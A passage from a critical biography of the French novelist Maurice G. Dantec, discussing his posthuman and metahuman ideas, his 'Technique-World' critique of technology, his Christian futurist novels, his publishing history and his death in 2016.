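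He was just as harsh on people who shared his interests. In the second volume, he accuses cyberpunk of "metaphysical ignorance" and says the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk seems resigned to a science that serves the market. He also refuses to choose between Californian optimism about computers, which he compares to soy sauce, and French social pessimism, which he compares to mayonnaise. Lambert nevertheless places him in an old French tradition of pessimism. That seems right, since Dantec gives far more reasons for despair than for hope, and his hope depends almost entirely on a being who does not yet exist.

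### Posthuman and metahuman

Dantec distinguished two such beings, the posthuman and the metahuman. The posthuman is a future human whom technology has improved physically, while the metahuman is more advanced morally and spiritually. Dantec never set out the distinction in full, so De Mulder pieced it together from scattered remarks.

Dantec mostly wrote about the posthuman as a joke. In the diary it is a "super-ape" with about ten penises and some ovaries plugged straight into the internet. Its mouth can deliver several university lectures at once in languages programmed by Microsoft, and it believes a few gadgets have turned it into a superman. He blamed this figure on academics in cultural studies.

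Along with the abuse, Dantec offered an argument against enthusiasts for merging with machines, who like to say that the body is obsolete. He replied that digital components go through a new generation every two years and that the principles behind them change every decade, so anyone who exchanges flesh for hardware gets something that becomes obsolete faster than the body. This is a fair answer to people who promise a permanent improvement, but it works less well against those who just want replaceable parts.

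De Mulder cites these passages from the first volume, but Lambert places the closing attacks on the posthuman in the second. The page numbers nearly match, so one of them has probably named the wrong volume. Lambert is more likely to be right, because the diary for 1999 reaches the millennium celebrations well before those pages. If Lambert is right, the harshest mockery dates from about 2001, two years after *Babylon Babies*.

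On 16 October 2003, Dantec told the researcher Maud Granger Remy in an interview in Montreal that the posthuman would exist "in ten years". Taken literally, the prediction was wrong. In 2013 doctors were using implants to restore lost hearing or movement, but no device could turn a healthy person into a new kind of human. The prediction was more accurate as satire, since by then many people were connected to the internet all day.

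In the same interview, Dantec said that man must set the metahuman as his horizon in order to be man. He described this as a matter for each person, not a collective affair, and associated it with the messiah. Some of his other statements do not fit this well. In the second volume of his diary he calls for a "programme of higher hominisation", which sounds like a task for a whole society, and the diary also describes the metahuman's arrival as a cataclysm. In another interview he compared it to Christ appearing on the edge of the Roman Empire, something dangerous and accidental that nobody could forecast. It is hard to see how a person could work towards such an accident as they would towards a moral ideal.

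The words "posthuman" and "metahuman" fit Dantec's own fiction poorly, as the Zorn twins show. The twins are posthuman by origin, since they come from cloning and genetic alteration, and the characters in the novel use that word. But they have no machine parts and are not ridiculous. They can't be metahuman in the sense of the 2003 interview either, because newborns have not made any moral effort. They come closest to the unforeseen messiah on the edge of an empire.

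In Fieu's reading, Marie shares her name with Christ's mother, and science replaces the miraculous conception. Fieu sees the birth as a catastrophe for present-day humanity, but a welcome one, and cites a passage from the 1999 diary where Dantec writes that man was annihilated at Auschwitz and that what remains must give birth to its successor without delay. De Mulder, however, finds that Dantec presents the posthuman as decadent almost every time he mentions it, and places the cyborgs of *Villa Vortex* and the later novels in the same category.

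Fieu and De Mulder disagree partly because they rely on different texts. Fieu uses the novel and the first diary, while De Mulder uses the diaries as a whole, the interviews and *Villa Vortex*. Fieu also treats "posthuman" and Nietzsche's "superman" as the same thing, although Lambert shows that Dantec set them against each other. Dantec's own comment on *Babylon Babies*, in the second volume of the diary, helps to separate them. He wrote that he had tried to portray the most visible forms of contemporary nihilism, including "cyborg posthumanity". By contrast, he described the twins as a new branch of the human family and a "superior being", born before anyone had a philosophy fit to educate them.

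The simplest explanation is that Dantec used "post-human" in two senses. In the novel it means whatever comes after us, while in the diary it means a person with gadgets, so he needed another word there for the successor he wanted. He may have been tidying up the novel's meaning two years later, but he had already written in the first volume that a new human species would first require a new metaphysics.

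Dantec seems to have changed his mind about how the successor would arrive. In the first volume, Boileau finds, he still thought of Christ as a step in human evolution and of the "Successor of Man" as something that humanity would produce. By 2003 each person had to approach the metahuman alone, so one species could not replace another in this way. He still brought the twins back in the sequel, *Satellite Sisters* (2012), in which their bodies have become like those of angels, and their guardians escape a world government on Earth and begin to colonise Mars.

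## From Gallimard to Albin Michel: religion, politics and the last books, 2003 to 2016

### *Villa Vortex*

Gallimard published *Villa Vortex* in 2003 as the first volume of a planned trilogy, *Liber Mundi* ("Book of the World"). According to De Mulder, the Rosicrucians, an esoteric Christian movement, used that phrase for the universe, which they saw as a language through which God's Word expresses itself. Dantec had similar ambitions for the novel. One of its characters plans "a sort of general detective novel" that would connect all the levels of an investigation, so that a murder would lead to town planning, biology and metaphysics.

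The book has more than 800 pages, in four parts that Dantec calls Worlds. In the first, a policeman named Kernal hunts a serial killer after a young woman's body turns up in a disused power station. The killer has replaced her organs with microchips, circuit boards, optical fibre and small motors. The pathologist concludes that he killed her "to try to make her alive". When laboratory technicians get the mechanism to run, her jaw moves in rhythm and a disk plays her dying screams over a bossa nova beat.

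Kernal recognises the killer's model as *L'Ève future* ("The Future Eve", 1886) by Villiers de l'Isle-Adam, in which an inventor builds an artificial woman. The killer reverses Villiers's story, in which a machine receives a human soul, by turning human beings into machines. Kernal comes to think that the age is turning everyone into machines, as the killer does to individual women.

In the second World, Kernal looks for the killer in a former colleague's secret library, and then the detective plot breaks off. The third World is a metaphysical quest built around a manuscript by Paul Nitzos, an artist and war photographer who is Kernal's double. In the fourth, Kernal's body decomposes and he merges with other characters into a "bionic zombie", Franz Narkos. Dantec also tells Kernal directly that killing him on the first page would have saved months of work. The killer is identified in passing,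 as a man who died of bone cancer years earlier.

De Mulder calls *Villa Vortex* the novel of Dantec's break with his readers and his publisher. She can't decide how good it is. She finds that the last two Worlds read like automatic writing and suggests reading them as a long poem. Juan Asensio, one of the few critics who studied the book closely, saw it as an attempt to redeem language. De Mulder also shows that the first corpse stands for the whole novel. Kernal describes the corpse as an open book, and the police try to decipher it but never recover the contents of its memory chip. Many readers evidently found the novel just as hard to decipher.

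### The break with Gallimard

Albin Michel published Dantec's next novel, *Cosmos Incorporated*, in August 2005 and the third volume of his polemical diary in 2007.

De Mulder links the change to *Villa Vortex*, though she gives no sales figures. She writes that Gallimard disliked the direction Dantec had taken and did not accept his later books for the Série noire. She also says that she won't go into his relations with the publisher, which suggests that the break involved more than one unpopular novel.

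The book's form is more likely to have been the problem than its length alone. Gallimard had done well with the 635 pages of *Les Racines du mal*, and Albin Michel went on to accept the 774 pages of *Grande Jonction*. A crime list can sell a very long novel about catching a murderer, but it will have more trouble with one that shifts its focus away from him halfway through.

His politics may also have been a cause, because he was controversial by then. Durand and Sindaco, in *Postures et figures « néo-réactionnaires »*, describe the row that followed *Le Rappel à l'ordre* ("The Call to Order"), a short book by the essayist Daniel Lindenberg published in November 2002. Lindenberg argued that French intellectual life had swung to the right after decades of confidence in progress, and he named people he held responsible, including Dantec, the novelist Michel Houellebecq and the philosopher Alain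 Finkielkraut.

Lindenberg called them "new reactionaries" because many had started out on the left, some on the far left, and because they were reacting against May 1968, whereas older reactionaries had reacted against the French Revolution. He also suspected that ideas like theirs had indirectly helped Jean-Marie Le Pen, leader of the far-right National Front, reach the second round of the 2002 presidential election.

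The people Lindenberg had named protested more or less as a group, and many commentators accused him of shortcuts, weak arguments and personal attacks. Durand and Sindaco agree that he lumped together people from very different backgrounds. The list even included Alain Badiou, a far-left philosopher.

Dantec fits the description only in part, since by his own account he had barely been a leftist. He could hardly object to the word "reactionary", given his sympathy for "reactionary Catholicism". Lindenberg summed up the group's attitude as "it was better before", and Dantec did say that modern man had fallen below the contemporaries of Saint Augustine and the Greeks of Sparta. But he also wanted something new to come after man, which few people who long for the past want. SF Encyclopedia aptly calls his polemics right-wing and inflammatory "but not orthodox".

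Lindenberg's accusation was probably not why Dantec and Gallimard parted. Gallimard published *Villa Vortex* after the row had started, and Pierre Nora, a historian Lindenberg also named, was one of its editors. The firm also kept Dantec's first two diaries in its paperback series, and De Mulder cites printings from 2006 and 2007. If Gallimard had dropped him for his opinions, it would have had little reason to keep selling the books that contained them.

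This doesn't rule politics out. Gallimard may have tired of the controversy later, or found it easier to tolerate from an author whose novels sold. Durand and Sindaco also describe the case of Richard Millet, which shows how Gallimard could compromise in such a controversy. In 2012 Millet, an editor at Gallimard, published a "literary eulogy" of the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik with another publisher. After a public outcry he resigned from Gallimard's reading committee but kept his job as an editor. On the present evidence, the reception and form of *Villa Vortex* explain Dantec's departure better than his politics do.

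### The Technique-World

Dantec called a world wholly governed by technology the Technique-World (*Technique-Monde*). The idea covers institutions as well as devices. In *Villa Vortex*, "the Machine" is first the police headquarters where Kernal works, then the city, then society as a whole, with people as its cogs. Kernal concludes that human beings have become the artificial limbs of machines, since "we served them far more than we used them".

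Dantec makes the argument most fully in *American Black Box* (2007), the third volume of his diary. He begins by quoting Günther Anders, a German philosopher who criticised modern technology. He then contrasts the Enlightenment idea that people had always been thinking machines with his own belief that they were now turning into machines.

In a passage De Mulder quotes, Dantec writes that a man who becomes a machine loses his humanity, and with it something non-human on which that humanity rests. He also loses the powers that "Supernature", roughly God, gave him to make a world. Without those powers he can't control the things he made earlier. In the end he can't make machines at all, and "it is the machines that make him".

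This reasoning bases a prediction on a metaphor. An official who follows procedures all day may be a "cog", but he can still go home and repair a radio. Engineers in large, rule-bound organisations design most of the world's complicated machines, so living as a cog evidently doesn't destroy the ability to make things. The claim that people will lose this ability by forgetting God also depends on the belief that God gave it to them.

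Dantec's use of the word "machine" further weakens the argument. In the diaries he calls man a "computer-man" and a "biomachinic multitude", and he calls the brain a quantum machine. These phrases describe people as they already are, so it is hard to say what would change if they became machines. In *Villa Vortex* he is also enthusiastic about one kind of human machine, the writer. Kernal, writing in a bunker on methamphetamine, feels that he has become a "typewriter" in a laboratory. De Mulder explains that this mechanisation affects only the writer's mind, and that Dantec thought it could escape the control of the market. That distinction is real, but it implies that the harm comes from whoever controls the machine and that becoming one would be harmless in itself.

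A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. Bréan, in an article that De Mulder quotes, observes that science fiction about altered humans is mainly about the ideologies that would produce them. Such an ideology can take effect without implants or altered genes. It is enough to treat people as objects, as components of technical progress rather than its purpose. On this reading, "the machines make him" means that people adapt themselves to their systems. This is a reasonable complaint about modern life, and many critics of technology had made it before Dantec.

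Dantec made a stronger claim in an interview that Asensio published in 2006, saying that Evil, "as an identifiable and active principle", had lodged itself in the Technique-World. According to De Mulder, he always connected the process with Auschwitz. The camps support the moral half of his case, because the people who ran them treated human beings as material, but they don't show people losing control of technology, since the murderers still controlled their machinery.

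### Conversion and Christian futurism

Dantec became a Christian while he was writing *Villa Vortex*. In *American Black Box* he called his brain the laboratory of a "paradoxical conversion to the Christianity of the end of time". He pictured the Church as a fugitive, hunted into the crypts of a city that covers the world. The real Church had more than a billion members, but Dantec had always preferred small groups under siege, and had admired the first punks for similar reasons.

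He also wrote for *Égards*, a conservative French-language magazine in Quebec. It presumably suited him better than the Paris press, since its readers were unlikely to find his religion or politics embarrassing. In May 2006 he presented his views on technology at the Franco-Irish Literary Festival in Dublin, in a bilingual talk titled "Ich bin ein Dubliner".

Christian futurism is the usual label for the fiction he wrote after his conversion. It combines science fiction with Christian eschatology, the theology of the end of the world and the final fate of souls. The label applies above all to *Cosmos Incorporated* and its sequel, *Grande Jonction*, which Albin Michel published in August 2006. Dantec planned a third volume but never finished the trilogy.

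In *Cosmos Incorporated*, the Technique-World becomes a state called UniWorld, a totalitarian order run by computers that has taken over the earth. The hero, Plotkin, is a hit-man with implants in his nervous system, and someone has wiped his memory. He meets a "cyberdog", a former war animal with bionic parts and a vocabulary of about 400 words. According to SF Encyclopedia, Plotkin escapes from the planet as he discovers what he really is. He saves himself but leaves the system in place, which fits Dantec's statement in 2003 that each person must approach the metahuman alone.

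In *Grande Jonction*, a virus has crippled the world's electronics and left North America in ruins. Many survivors have several bionic implants, and almost all the androids are dead. The novel takes the diary's argument about obsolete hardware to an extreme, because people who have joined themselves to machines are vulnerable when the machines fail. It also reverses the prediction in *American Black Box* that machines would end up in charge.

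The American publisher Del Rey published both novels in Tina Kover's English translations, the first in 2008 and the second, as *Grand Junction*, in 2009. The film *Babylon A.D.*, also released in 2008, may have helped to interest an American publisher in French novels with so much theology. The composer Roland Auzet had already adapted the diaries for a show at Chalon-sur-Saône in January 2007, which the BnF lists as *Théâtre des opérations*.

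### *Artefact* and 11 September 2001

Dantec had already used the attacks on the World Trade Center in *Villa Vortex*. He returned to them in *Artefact* (2007), which shares its name with his old band and is subtitled *Machines à écrire 1.0* ("Typewriters 1.0"). The book consists of three stories whose connection is hard to see at first.

The first takes place in the South Tower on the day of the attacks. A humanoid alien, who describes himself as the future of an improved human race, rescues a young girl from the 91st floor. He had watched the attacks in advance on "the television of the future". "Men in black" chase the pair from New York to northern Quebec, where his people's ship is waiting. The girl survives, but the pursuers shoot the alien dead, and he comes back to life in a hospital room.

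In the second story, a writer who has lost his memory wakes in a white room in Italy, apparently in the alien's new body, and finds a typewriter that types out his life. The image recalls William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch*. The writer's reflections end in theology, with ideas from Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century Greek bishop.

The third story follows a serial killer who calls the devil his brother. He sets fire to part of Montreal, starts an epidemic, and films his crimes for visitors to his website. It is unclear whether he is another form of the earlier heroes or whether the final catastrophe really happens.

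David Boucher (2019), in *Sociocriticism of science fiction and of its representation*, reads the book as a response to public fear after the attacks. H. G. Wells made his aliens invaders, and American films of the 1950s used alien invasion to represent communism, but Dantec's alien is a hero who does what the New York firefighters did. The terrorists fill the role of the invader at first, but a Westerner completes the destruction. He burns a city as the hijackers had burned the towers, and then goes much further.

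Boucher sees the killer as a product of his own culture, with its voyeurism and appetite for sensation. The killer's catchphrase, "The world is a party! Life is a game!", comes from a Montreal weekly paper. Boucher compares the crimes with what Guy Debord called the society of the spectacle, in which people experience their lives as a series of images. Dantec had read the Situationists as a boy and probably had Debord in mind.

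*Artefact* is more interesting on this subject than Dantec's polemics. Boucher quotes one in which Dantec predicted a "decisive and cataclysmic" clash between civilisations. In the novel, the West has an enemy abroad and a worse one at home. Boucher takes the killer to mean that everyone shares the blame for society's destruction, and connects this with Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*. Boucher's reading is a fair account of what Dantec believed, but it is worth very little as evidence of decline, because Dantec invented both the killer and the audience he needed.

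Boucher also argues that the alien's powers and knowledge of the future make him the book's voice of truth. That may be too simple, because the alien foresees the attacks and still fails to get home. Dantec gave him no more power over events than other people have.

### The last books

*Comme le fantôme d'un jazzman dans la station Mir en déroute* ("Like the Ghost of a Jazzman in the Stricken Mir Station") followed *Artefact*, in 2008 according to the BnF. In 2010, seven years after *Villa Vortex*, Dantec published *Métacortex*, the second volume of *Liber Mundi*, but he never wrote the third. The change of publisher may partly explain the seven-year gap, since Albin Michel is unlikely to have wanted to start with the second volume of another firm's unsuccessful series.

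Dantec moved from two of the largest literary publishers in France to a newcomer for *Satellite Sisters*, the sequel to *Babylon Babies*. BAnQ's *Bibliographie du Québec* (2013), the Quebec national library's list of new books, records it as a 509-page novel from Éditions Ring in Paris, with a copyright date of 2012. Its ISBN is the first in Ring's block of numbers, so it was probably the firm's first book. If one counts from Toorop's first appearance in *La Sirène rouge*, the novel belongs to Dantec's only series to go beyond two volumes, though he had not announced it as a trilogy.

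Éditions Inculte almost certainly first published his last novel, *Les Résidents* ("The Residents"), in 2014. It was the fourth publisher of his novels in little more than ten years. The BnF lists the book under 2016, which may be the date of a reissue. Author Wars is generally the weaker source, but its catalogue entry *Les résidents*, which draws on Amazon and the library database WorldCat, identifies a particular edition, a 651-page Inculte paperback from 2014 with an ISBN.

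### Death and later reputation

Dantec died in Montreal on 25 June 2016, less than two weeks after his fifty-seventh birthday. Médecine des Arts' *Biography* gives the cause as a heart attack.

Two years later the Paris publisher Séguier brought out a biography, *Maurice G. Dantec*, by Hubert Artus. Fieu, who had written on the twins of *Babylon Babies*, then published *Nouvelle décadence* ("New Decadence") with L'Harmattan in 2023. The title takes up a theme that runs through the diaries and Boucher's reading of *Artefact*. Reviewers in Italy returned to *Les Racines du mal* when it was reissued there the same year. Dantec wrote the novel, which features an unusual computer, while he was still a crime writer, before his conversion and his quarrels.
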